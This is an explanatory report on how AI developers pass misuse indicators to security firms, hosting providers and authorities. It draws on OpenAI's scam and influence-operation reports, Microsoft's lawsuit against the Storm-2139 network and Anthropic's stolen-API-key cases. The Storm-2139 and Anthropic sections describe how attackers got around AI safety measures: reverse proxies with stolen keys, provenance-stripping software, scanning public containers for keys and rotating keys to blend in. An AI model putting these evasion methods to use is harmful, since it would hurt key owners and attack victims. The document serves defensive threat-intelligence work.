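# How AI developers share signs of misuse with security firms and hosting providers

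## What an AI developer can see of misuse, and who can act on it

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), regularly find customers using the models for fraud, computer intrusion, espionage or propaganda. They ban the accounts, publish reports on some of the cases, and pass details such as account names, web domains and server addresses to other firms and governments. This sharing comes from computer security, where defenders have long traded signs of attack because an attacker who shows up in one network often shows up in others.

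When an AI developer bans an attacker, the attacker loses access to the developer's model but keeps their servers, websites and email accounts. Other companies provide these and may not know what they are used for. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and the people behind it may use different AI models at different points in their work. Hosting providers, which rent out servers, storage or website space, are among the companies that can act, because they can suspend a customer.

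### What the developer sees and what the host sees

Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects an account holder's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It collects the person's prompts and any files, images or audio they upload. It also logs the IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet), browser, device and times of access. OpenAI receives some information from what it calls its "trusted security and safety partners".

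Businesses mostly use the models through an API, which lets their own software send requests. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to be charged. Many of these customers run their own products, so the AI developer sees the key and the prompts sent with it, but only the customer may know who typed them. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts, responses and the output of its classifiers (automated filters that score content for likely misuse) for up to 30 days. Anthropic also deletes most API content within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows it to keep flagged content for two years and the classifier scores for seven.

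Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no content, which makes it harder to detect misuse that shows only across multiple requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore required 30 days' retention for its most capable class of models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. But when a customer uses one of these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google.

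OpenAI is trying to detect misuse while keeping its zero-retention promise. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which automated checks look for patterns across a customer's requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Staff can cut a customer off based on that information, but they can't warn anyone else, because they have no server address to pass on unless the customer volunteers one. OpenAI reserves the right to keep and read flagged content from particular customers while it investigates severe risks, but it tells them in writing beforehand.

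A hosting provider knows which customer held which address at which time, how that customer pays, which other addresses the server exchanges traffic with, and roughly how much. It receives complaints about spam, fraud or attacks through an "abuse desk", a mailbox or web form that most hosts run. It does not normally read what is on the server, and encryption hides much of the content of the traffic. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, a guide issued through the Internet Engineering Task Force, point out that attackers increasingly use the same encrypted protocol as ordinary websites, so their instructions to infected machines blend in with normal web traffic. A developer may therefore have a plain-language account of what a server is for but no power over it, while the host can act but has little reason to look until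 somebody complains.

### Indicators and methods

An indicator is a specific detail that helps others recognise the same activity, such as an IP address, a domain name, an account name, or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). An indicator of compromise is a narrower kind, which shows that a system has come under attack or is being used in one. The standard example is the address of a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to send instructions to compromised systems. The email address behind a banned ChatGPT account is an indicator, but it does not by itself show that anyone has broken into a system.

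Tactics and techniques are how an attacker works, including whom they target, how they get in, and what they do once inside. Security people often rank signs of attack by how hard they are for the attacker to change, using the "Pyramid of Pain" that David Bianco proposed in 2013. Hashes are at the bottom because, as Paine and colleagues explain, an attacker can change a program's hash just by recompiling it. IP addresses are next, since getting a new one may mean finding a new provider and editing some code. Above them are domain names, then the traces that an attack leaves on machines and networks, then the attacker's tools. Working methods are at the top, because changing them can mean devising a new attack.

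Descriptions of an attacker's methods stay useful longer than file hashes, but they are less precise. A hash matches one file and almost never raises a false alarm, whereas a description of a method can also fit innocent people, and applying it takes a trained analyst. Methods are also much harder to find. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open community for sharing threat information, held about 5.4 million ordinary IP addresses and 65 million domain names, but only 631 entries for groups and their methods.

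Indicators that attackers can easily change still have some value, since attackers do not always bother to change them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its industry partners once gave defenders a list for spotting APT33, a state-sponsored hacking group. It contained five IP addresses, seven domain names, and nine hashes and email subject lines.

AI developers' logs can contain the part of this pyramid that is hardest for attackers to change, in the attackers' own words. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence campaign whose operators had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, which gave away some of their security precautions. A security firm can turn that sort of knowledge into rules for detecting the next attempt, but hosting providers can do very little with it because they need an address and a time.

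### Reports, private messages and feeds

A developer can publish its findings in a threat report that anyone can read, including potential victims the developer could not have identified. Public reports are well suited to describing attackers' methods, which remain useful to know for longer than server addresses do. Addresses may be out of date by the time a report is written, and attackers can read the report too. Developers differ in how many indicators they publish, which has led to some dispute.

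Under an agreement, a developer can privately send chosen recipients details that it would not publish, and the recipients can ask questions. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has a checklist that is a useful model for these messages. The checklist covers addresses, domains and hashes, the dates and times they were active, their role in the attack, and how confident the sender is. For AI cases, it adds the adversarial prompt and enough of the model's response to show that the attack worked. Sharing this information is voluntary, and the law limits some of it.

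It is often unclear who gets such messages. After disabling a set of accounts that were producing phishing emails, OpenAI shared indicators with unnamed "industry partners". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists governments, threat intelligence partners and the public. Neither mentions a hosting provider, though the "partners" may include one. OpenAI's privacy policy permits sharing personal data with authorities, "industry peers" and other third parties, but it explicitly mentions hosting companies only as OpenAI's own suppliers.

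A feed is a continuing, machine-readable stream of indicators that recipients can act on automatically. Feeds are attractive because they are fast. OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)* contrasts defences that deploy in seconds with ones that take hours or days. But feeds spread mistakes just as fast. They also tend to lose context, because Paine and colleagues have found in their experience that people censor themselves more when sharing with large groups or with groups whose members do not trust one another. Paine and colleagues warn that an address without context is not much use, because the recipient cannot judge whether to log, watch or block it.

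STIX, maintained by the standards body OASIS, is the common format for such exchanges. In a STIX file, one entry might describe an address, another a piece of malicious software, and a third the relationship between them, such as "communicates with". Further entries can add the campaign, the suspected attacker and the techniques. Both people and programs can read the file. A companion standard, TAXII, carries the files over an encrypted web connection. Under OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), the producer keeps a collection on a server and recipients request data from it. The standard reserves a place for channels that would push new data to recipients but leaves them for a later version, so how quickly a warning arrives depends on how often the recipient asks.

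Senders commonly attach a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, whichever route they use, to show how widely recipients may share the message. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol. The definitions below follow CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022).

| Label | Where the recipient may pass the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nowhere |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Within its own organisation, to those who need to know |
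| TLP:AMBER | Within its own organisation and to its clients, if they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Within its community, but not on public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anywhere |

"Clients" here means those who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, and a hosting provider is often not a client in that sense. By CISA's reading, a company that receives a TLP:AMBER warning must ask the sender before forwarding it even to the firm that runs its website. A sender who wants a hosting provider to be told can include that permission in the original message. The labels are not legally binding, and they are easy to confuse. Paine and colleagues, for example, swap the definitions of the two amber labels.

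### One address, from prompt to suspension

The following case is invented, and its address comes from a block that the internet's administrators set aside for examples.

Suppose a user of an AI coding assistant pastes in a program that copies saved passwords from a web browser and sends them to the IP address 203.0.113.40. The user asks why the connection keeps failing, and a classifier flags the session. So far the AI developer has good reason to suspect the address but much less reason to suspect the user, because the same program might be pasted in by an analyst who had just found it on a colleague's laptop, or by a professional tester breaking into a client's network with permission. If the customer had a zero-retention agreement, the developer might know only that this type of activity had occurred.

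On Tuesday an investigator reads the account's other flagged sessions and finds requests to hide the program from antivirus software, along with a file of what appear to be real people's passwords. The developer bans the account. In a similar real case, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to develop password-stealing software and remote-control tools, and linked them to Russian-speaking criminals partly through their posts in a Telegram channel. That operator used short-lived hosting and proxies, which disguise where a connection comes from. If the requests came in on a stolen API key, the ban falls on the victim of the theft. Any ban also alerts the attacker, who may then move the server.

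On Wednesday the developer checks public registers to find which company holds the block containing the address, then writes to that host and to a security firm. A good message gives the address, the exact times with their time zone, the server's apparent role and a level of confidence. That confidence should probably be modest, because the developer has only seen the address in a piece of text and has not watched stolen data arrive there. The user may have mistyped it, or the server may never have worked. If the developer marks the message TLP:AMBER and sends it only to the security firm, the firm needs permission to forward it to the host.

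The security firm can act the same day, but only to protect its own customers. It searches their past network logs for connections to 203.0.113.40, which may reveal people whose passwords have already been stolen, and it adds the address to its block list.

When the host opens the message on Friday, it has to work out who was renting the address on Monday. Cloud companies regularly reassign addresses, so without the times in the message the host could easily pick the wrong customer. Paine and colleagues treat such an address as less precise evidence than a server that the attacker owns outright. They treat a legitimate web server that an attacker has broken into as less precise still. In that last case the customer is a victim who needs a phone call and help cleaning up. If the machine carries several hundred small websites, suspending it takes all of them down.

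In this case, the host's records are clear enough for it to suspend the server and keep a copy of the disk. The same customer has held the address for two weeks, the traffic consists of thousands of brief connections from home broadband lines, and the abuse desk has an earlier complaint on file. The host might also have done nothing, since a voluntary message sets no deadline and abuse desks receive a great many of them. A developer who hears nothing back cannot tell whether the host disagreed, fixed the problem without replying, or never read the message.

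A few weeks later the host rents 203.0.113.40 to a bakery. The block will have lapsed by then if the security firm automatically lowers its confidence in old indicators, as Paine and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, some of the bakery's customers cannot open its website.

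## OpenAI's reports on scams and influence campaigns

OpenAI's public threat reporting began in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced that five hacking groups with government ties had been using OpenAI's models, mostly to look things up, translate text and fix code. Two of the groups were from China, and one each was from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI closed the accounts. Microsoft also published a set of categories for the ways attackers use language models, and OpenAI was still using those categories to sort its hacking cases in October 2025.

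In May 2024 OpenAI added influence campaigns, attempts to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are, to its misuse reports. Michigan Public (2024) reported that a Russian network called Doppelganger and a Chinese one called Spamouflage had both used OpenAI's tools to write social media comments in several languages. OpenAI added scams in February 2025, starting with a new criminal operation in Cambodia. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks. The earlier reports cover many cases each (the one from June 2025 has ten), while those since June 2026 cover one or two.

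Most of the cases follow a template that covers who the users were, how they behaved, what the model produced for them, and what effect it had. If OpenAI passed information to anyone, it usually mentions this in a sentence near the end, without saying what the information was.

### A scam network in Poipet

A typical example is OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on July 31, 2026. The investigation started with a lead from WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, and uncovered a network of ChatGPT accounts. The accounts very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city on the Thai border where journalists have repeatedly found scam compounds.

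The network ran several frauds at once. Some operators posed as romantic partners and later suggested investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake gambling bonuses, or pretended to be police and demanded fines. OpenAI describes the common pattern as a "ping" (making contact), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money). At the end, the operators asked for a deposit and a screenshot of the transfer. They used ChatGPT throughout, to translate messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram and to produce images of passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen.

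People also used the same accounts for the compound's paperwork. They kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and translated discussions of visa overstays. They made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but some of the people typing the prompts may have been prisoners. This complicates sharing account names from this network with police, who cannot tell from a name whether the account belongs to a boss or a captive.

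OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to keep the users from coming back, and shared "relevant indicators" with "industry partners and relevant authorities". It did not name the recipients or publish any of the indicators. It dates the disruption only to "earlier this year", so outsiders cannot tell how long the warning took to reach anyone. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' own messages that they may have been in touch with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but it could not verify the losses.

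WhatsApp could close accounts if OpenAI sent it phone numbers, and a bank could stop payments if it got account details. OpenAI's public report includes a picture of the fake trading screen but no address for any such site, so a hosting provider could not act on it.

### Leads from Meta, and one from a competitor

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI says that it and Meta each shared information about scammers that contributed to further investigations and enforcement. In one case in the report, a Cambodian operation used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to US phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The messages invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts chatted about investing, one posing as an expert and the rest as satisfied or hesitant customers. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it in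 one block. The case suggests why the two companies need each other's information, since OpenAI could see the script and Meta's WhatsApp could see the accounts that posted it. WhatsApp banned the groups, although OpenAI does not say whether its information led to the bans.

Meta also supplied the lead for a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing posts for Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. OpenAI found that the same user was also producing long articles for real African news sites, many under the byline "Dr Manuel Godsin". It found that byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. Meta banned the Pages but could not remove the articles from the news sites.

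Competitors can help each other through published reports alone. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on an influence campaign that had used Claude, and OpenAI recognised the actor as the one behind "A2Z", a campaign whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned in 2024. OpenAI credits Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the match but does not say which detail identified the actor. Both companies had already acted against the campaigns they had found, so the match did more to help them understand the actor, and perhaps recognise it next time, than to stop a campaign.

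An exact indicator can make this kind of matching much easier. In another October 2025 case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already published reports on overlapping activity. Any company with the address in its customer records could make the same match.

### What OpenAI prints, and what happened to the sites

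The February 2026 report has no list of indicators, so readers have to pick them out of the text and screenshots. OpenAI gives the domains of revealscum, a site that published personal information about Chinese dissidents, and andaluciamorisca, a Spanish-language site that carried material from Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. It prints the domain of Perfil in the same style, with brackets around the dot to prevent accidental clicks, but Perfil is an Argentine news site where the operators of a different campaign had left comments. A program that blocked every domain in the report would therefore block a news outlet.

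OpenAI also names some Facebook Pages, including "El Horizonte" and "Kenya Watchtower", previously called "Farmtown5". It names two fake dating platforms, LoveCode and SexAction, but the text does not include their domains. The text also omits the domains of at least six fake law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims, and of a site that imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

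OpenAI records what happened to only a few of these:

- Meta banned the Pages in the African campaign.
- The website of Nimbus Hub Consulting, a front that invited US officials and analysts to paid consultations, had gone offline by the time of the report. OpenAI does not say whether a host removed it or the operators abandoned it.
- The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings about the fake recovery service. The FBI's came out in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report.
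- OpenAI had first exposed revealscum in May 2024. The site came up again in its investigation of a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement, but OpenAI does not say whether it was still online.

A case from August 2026 was a clearer test of what public exposure does to a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community with a street address in Israel. ChatGPT users in Russia had been promoting it on five social media platforms. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people. OpenAI named the institute but did not mention sharing information with anyone. About a week later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, a former US intelligence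 official still described the website in the present tense. It listed at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had heard of it.

A host that read OpenAI's account might reasonably hesitate to remove a think tank's site for its politics. OpenAI had found AI-generated text in the social media posts, not in the articles on the site, and it could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to some real people in Israel who seemed to represent the think tank. A copyright complaint from one of the publishers would probably give the host a stronger reason to remove the site than a warning about propaganda.

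OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America to do genuine research, apparently without telling them who they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators seem to have controlled the center through a persona named "Mia Clark". The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors under their names.

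These campaigns were more effective than most earlier ones. OpenAI rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one platform, no spread) to 6. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reported ratings of 4 and 5, the first that OpenAI considered high-impact. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

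The editors of those outlets could have withdrawn the articles. But *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not name any of the roughly one dozen publications that ran the Iranian pieces. OpenAI had found nearly 100 articles, published from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of the disclosure. It may have written to the editors privately, but the only recipients Bot Mutiny mentions are "relevant authorities".

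### A pool of scam signals

On December 2, 2025, OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a Dutch non-profit whose participants include governments, police, telecoms companies and technology firms. As a "Foundation Member", OpenAI contributes to the alliance's research, advisory board and cross-industry work. OpenAI's head of intelligence and investigations said the company would use the alliance to "share insights", but the announcement does not commit OpenAI to supplying indicators.

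In 2024 the alliance founded the Global Signal Exchange with Google and Oxford Information Labs, a British research company that manages the software. The exchange collects reports of scam activity that its members found separately, adds context from a store of more than 8.5 billion data points, and distributes the results. Each verified partner gets a dashboard showing the data most relevant to it. The exchange encourages partners with their own stream of abuse reports to contribute it, and is designed to give feedback that rewards fast reporting, action and accuracy.

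By May 2025 the exchange held more than 220 million signals from 29 data providers, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Internet's Top Scambaiter Kitboga Joins Global Signal Exchange*. The providers included Google; Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses and domains involved in spam; and Abusix, which makes software for abuse desks. Anyone with a legitimate interest in online scams, or the ability to act against them, can apply to join. That would include hosting providers. A host that could see many members' reports about its own servers would depend less on a single email from an AI developer.

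It is unclear whether OpenAI contributes to the exchange. The announcement of its membership in the alliance does not mention the exchange, which is a separate non-profit and takes on its own partners. The May 2025 list of providers predates OpenAI's membership by half a year.

### Who receives the information

In these reports, OpenAI names only one company, Meta (including WhatsApp), with which it exchanged information about scammers. It describes the other recipients only as broad groups.

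| Report | Named source of a lead or partner | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Microsoft, as partner | Joint disclosure with Microsoft |
| OpenAI, June 2025, case of fake IT workers | None | "Relevant industry peers and authorities" |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Meta; Anthropic, through its public report | Meta; unnamed "industry partners" |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Meta | None named for any case |
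| June 2026 | None | None named |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | WhatsApp | "Industry partners and relevant authorities" |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | None | None named |
| October 2026, as told by Bot Mutiny | None | "Relevant authorities" |

OpenAI does not identify any recipient as a hosting provider, a domain registrar (which sells domain names and can suspend them), or a content delivery network (which relays a website's traffic through its own servers). Microsoft rents out servers on a large scale, but it took part in the 2024 disclosure as an investigator.

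Content delivery networks can hide where a site is hosted. If a scam site uses one, a public lookup usually leads to the network, and only the network's operator knows the address of the server behind it. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a group of Chinese-speaking hackers had asked ChatGPT for help disguising their command traffic in this way.

It makes sense for OpenAI to deal mainly with social media companies, because they control how far most of this material spreads. In one case in the February 2026 report, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Closing the large account would probably have done more to limit the tweets' spread than banning the ChatGPT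 user.

The Cambodian operation behind the fake dating platforms LoveCode and SexAction bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where human operators steered them to one of the two platforms. There they had to complete "tasks" that required larger and larger payments by bank transfer or digital wallet. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The advertising platform, Telegram, the payment companies and the sites' hosting providers could each have interrupted the scheme at a different point, but OpenAI does not say that it contacted any of them.

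### Scammers who start again

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that large scam centres very often respond to a disruption by changing some of their behaviour to avoid detection and trying to restart. OpenAI presents this as a reason to share more, since other companies need to know what has changed. That is a fair argument, but the restarts also mean that sharing may not shut scammers down, and that the number of banned networks is a poor guide to how many have stopped.

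When WhatsApp banned the investment groups, the scammers had to explain to their targets where the groups had gone, so they used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the ban on false reports from a competitor. Some targets may have become suspicious and left, but the scammers could still send one of these messages to OpenAI's investigator over WhatsApp.

Influence operators try to come back after bans too. In June 2025 OpenAI described a marketing company in the Philippines that had posted thousands of political comments on TikTok and Facebook. Its staff appeared to have tried several times to return after the first bans. Other operators can carry on without ChatGPT. A Chinese-linked network on X was still active after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, and the Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of it. Social media companies also find accounts without OpenAI's help. In OpenAI's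 *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators traced a group of fake accounts that X had apparently already suspended on its own.

The best evidence that exposing a campaign changes how its operators behave comes from "Stop News", a Russian campaign that OpenAI first reported in October 2024. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign online interference, found that the campaign's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. When the operators returned to ChatGPT in 2025, they mostly asked for text. They had also started making videos with an AI-generated newsreader, using ChatGPT to write the scripts and apparently other companies' tools to produce the videos.

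The returning campaign reached few people. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most successful video had 63,300 views. This small reach may not be due to the earlier disruption, since the campaign had probably never been very successful. OpenAI originally rated it 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating to 2.

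The cases suggest that sharing can get accounts and Pages closed and helps companies find parts of an operation they could not see alone. Showing that sharing reduces fraud overall would require figures for how long networks stay down and how much money victims lose before and after a ban, which OpenAI does not give.

Websites seem to be a weak spot. A year after OpenAI exposed "Stop News", the campaign was still publishing on sites that posed as the same African and British news outlets. If the hosts had suspended these sites, the operators could still have bought new domains, but they would have lost their existing links and any audience they had built. OpenAI does not say whether anyone asked the hosts to act or told the administrators of the British websites that strangers were adding articles.

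## Stolen API keys in Microsoft's court action and Anthropic's 2026 cases

Most of what an AI developer knows about a customer, such as their name, email address and payment card, helps identify an attacker only if the attacker opened the account. Someone using a stolen API key appears in the logs as the key's owner, so reporting the account to the police points them to the victim. Banning the account may shut down a business whose software depends on the model, while the attacker switches to another stolen key.

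Some details still lead back to the thief, mainly the prompts and the IP address the requests come from. Requests from an unfamiliar machine should stand out if a company always calls the model from the same two servers, but much less if it has staff in twenty countries. The developer has to work out which requests are the thief's before sharing any, because a mistake could expose the account owner's confidential work.

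Cancelling the stolen key is usually better than banning the account, because the owner can create a new key and carry on. However, software that uses the old key will stop working until someone updates it with the new one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases from the previous nine months, lists three ways a thief benefits from a stolen AI key or account. The thief can sell it ("loot"), run attacks using computing that somebody else pays for ("compute"), and make the activity look like the owner's ("cover"). Thieves find many keys where customers have accidentally left them, such as in published code, mobile apps and websites.

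Stolen keys often pass through brokers to resellers, who sell cheap access to AI models and switch to new keys as the old ones run out. The person typing the prompts is then neither the key's owner nor the thief, and may not know that the access is stolen.

### Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139, which used stolen API keys to sell access to AI models. The keys belonged to customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

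Microsoft's investigation began in July 2024, when its AI incident team noticed that someone was using a customer's API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team cancelled the key and then saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board. Microsoft attaches a record of origin, called Content Credentials, to images that its AI produces, and this helped investigators trace the source of many of the images. The network's software could remove the record, so this method may have missed some images.

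Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, writes in the post *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group collected keys that customers had exposed on public websites. But Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says that Microsoft does not know exactly how the defendants got all of the keys.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into three groups. "Creators" wrote the software, "providers" adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several price levels, and "users" made the images. A user typed a request into a program on their own computer. The program sent it to a reverse proxy, a server that passed the request on to Azure with a stolen key and returned the image. Microsoft's servers therefore received requests from the proxy, not directly from the user.

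The operation depended on several other companies, which the complaint names because Microsoft had to show that the case belonged in a Virginia court.

| Part of the operation | Company behind it |
|---|---|
| Server where the proxy saved images | Amazon Web Services |
| Connection between the proxy and Azure | Cloudflare |
| Registry for the network's .net domain | Verisign |
| Registry for the .org site with the download page | Public Interest Registry |
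| Site holding some of the source code | GitHub, which Microsoft owns |

Amazon could have suspended the server and kept a copy of its contents. Cloudflare could have closed the connection and looked up the account that set it up. The Public Interest Registry could have done much less, because the download page was on Rentry, a site where anyone can post text, and a registry can only switch off a whole domain. Microsoft describes Amazon, Cloudflare and the two registries as victims of the scheme. It does not say whether it warned any of them before going to court.

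The court issued a temporary restraining order that let Microsoft take over one of the network's domains. A Microsoft spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* that traffic to the domain would now go to a "sinkhole", a server where Microsoft's investigators could study it. The spokesperson said Microsoft also got expedited discovery, which lets a plaintiff demand records earlier than usual, and measures to preserve evidence at the places that hosted parts of the network. This is the clearest sign in the case that hosting providers received a request, although the spokesperson did not name them.

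Court filings can contain incorrect indicators. According to teiss, a security news site, Microsoft asked to seize the domain aitism.net. The amended complaint uses that spelling in some places but omits the first "i" in others, including the passage that asks the judge to take the domain out of the defendants' control. Anyone who copied the misspelled version into a block list would have blocked the wrong site.

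Microsoft originally sued ten unidentified people. After the court made the case public in January 2025, members of the network began speculating about who the ten were. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. In February Microsoft named four people it accused of being at the centre of the network: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

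These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a public page that follows the case, lists no news after January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations that runs to June 2026, says the action cut off the network's revenue but mentions no arrest or judgment. It reports such results for other cases, including prison sentences in Egypt for members of a group that sold phishing kits.

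Microsoft takes the quarrels among the members as evidence of a powerful deterrent effect. The quarrels gave investigators leads and show that the lawsuit frightened some people, but not that the trade in stolen keys shrank. In its complaint, Microsoft predicted that the defendants would probably resume their attacks if they got more keys. The security writer Schneier, in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the lawsuit "a positive move" but was not sure it would matter in the end.

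### Could a developer without its own cloud do the same?

Microsoft had an unusual amount of information because it ran both the model and the cloud service around it. It could see the prompts, the keys sent with them and what its content filters decided. It also knew which customers owned the keys, so it could replace the keys and help those customers improve their security. OpenAI had made the image model, but the keys were for Microsoft's service. A developer that sells its models through another company's cloud may have to rely on that company to notice a theft.

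Microsoft needed a court order partly because owning a cloud gave it no power over a server at Amazon or a domain in Verisign's registry. A developer without a cloud could ask for the same order. Some of Microsoft's legal claims would carry over fairly easily, such as its claims that the thieves interfered with its customer contracts and that the images misused its trademark, since their metadata named Microsoft as the source. The claim that thieves broke into the plaintiff's computers might be harder to make for a developer that rents its computers.

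Companies that do not run large clouds have taken part in similar court actions. In 2023 the software company Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, joined Microsoft in a court action against servers that hosted pirated copies of Fortra's security-testing tool. In 2024 LF Projects, part of the Linux Foundation, helped Microsoft seize 240 domains from the sellers of phishing kits. But both actions involved Microsoft, whose Digital Crimes Unit has done this kind of work since 2008. A small AI developer would probably do better to join such a case than to start one alone.

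Going to court is also slow. Microsoft discovered the thefts in late July 2024 and filed its complaint on December 19, almost five months later. Microsoft ended the use of the keys in the complaint by invalidating and replacing them, and the defendants had apparently stopped using them by the end of September. The court order was more useful for identifying people and taking away a domain that the defendants could have kept using with new keys.

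A court order is also useful when the hosting provider itself enables the crime. RedVDS, which Microsoft and police forces disrupted in January 2026, rented cheap, disposable virtual computers to criminals, and an email to its abuse desk would mainly have warned them. Microsoft links RedVDS to about $70 million in reported fraud losses in the United States since March 2025.

Reporting a stolen key to the right company is useful even without a lawsuit. Microsoft found that one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google keys, which Google could have cancelled at once. Microsoft did not say in its complaint whether it told Google. Because anyone who sees a working key can use it, the sender should give it only to the company that issued it or to its owner. But cancelling a key carries less risk than blocking a server address, because an address, unlike a key, may be rented to someone else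 a few weeks later.

### A month on other people's keys

Anthropic's September report identifies the attackers it tracks by group numbers beginning with GTG. In spring 2026, GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist, attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and companies that supplied their software. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

The activist wrote a program that searched public containers, which are packages of ready-to-run software, for keys their owners had left inside. It tested each key and rotated among the working ones, so the attack traffic blended in with the owners' own. Rotating keys probably also made the activity harder to spot, since each account would show only part of it. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked. The stolen material included about 140,000 records from a political campaign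 platform, some of which gave people's political opinions. The activist also built a search engine on the dark web that let visitors search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

The key owners had the best chance of stopping this early. They could have watched for requests from unfamiliar addresses or charges that did not match their own use, and cancelled the key. A small customer would probably notice the charges sooner than a large one. Sites where people publish containers could also have searched them for keys and warned the owners before a thief found the keys.

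Anthropic published the addresses the activist's traffic came from, along with domains and services the activist controlled. If one of those addresses belonged to a rented server, its host could have checked who was renting it at the time. The dark-web search engine was harder to act against because dark-web services hide where their servers are, leaving no obvious host to contact.

### Ten servers at Amazon

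GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them, a French speaker who used the name "frkoo", ran ten servers at Amazon Web Services. The servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for passwords and keys, and sent the working passwords and keys to a Telegram group.

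The affiliates also stole their victims' AI keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. frkoo also used it to keep building an online shop for stolen payment cards, on a domain that imitated the French national police.

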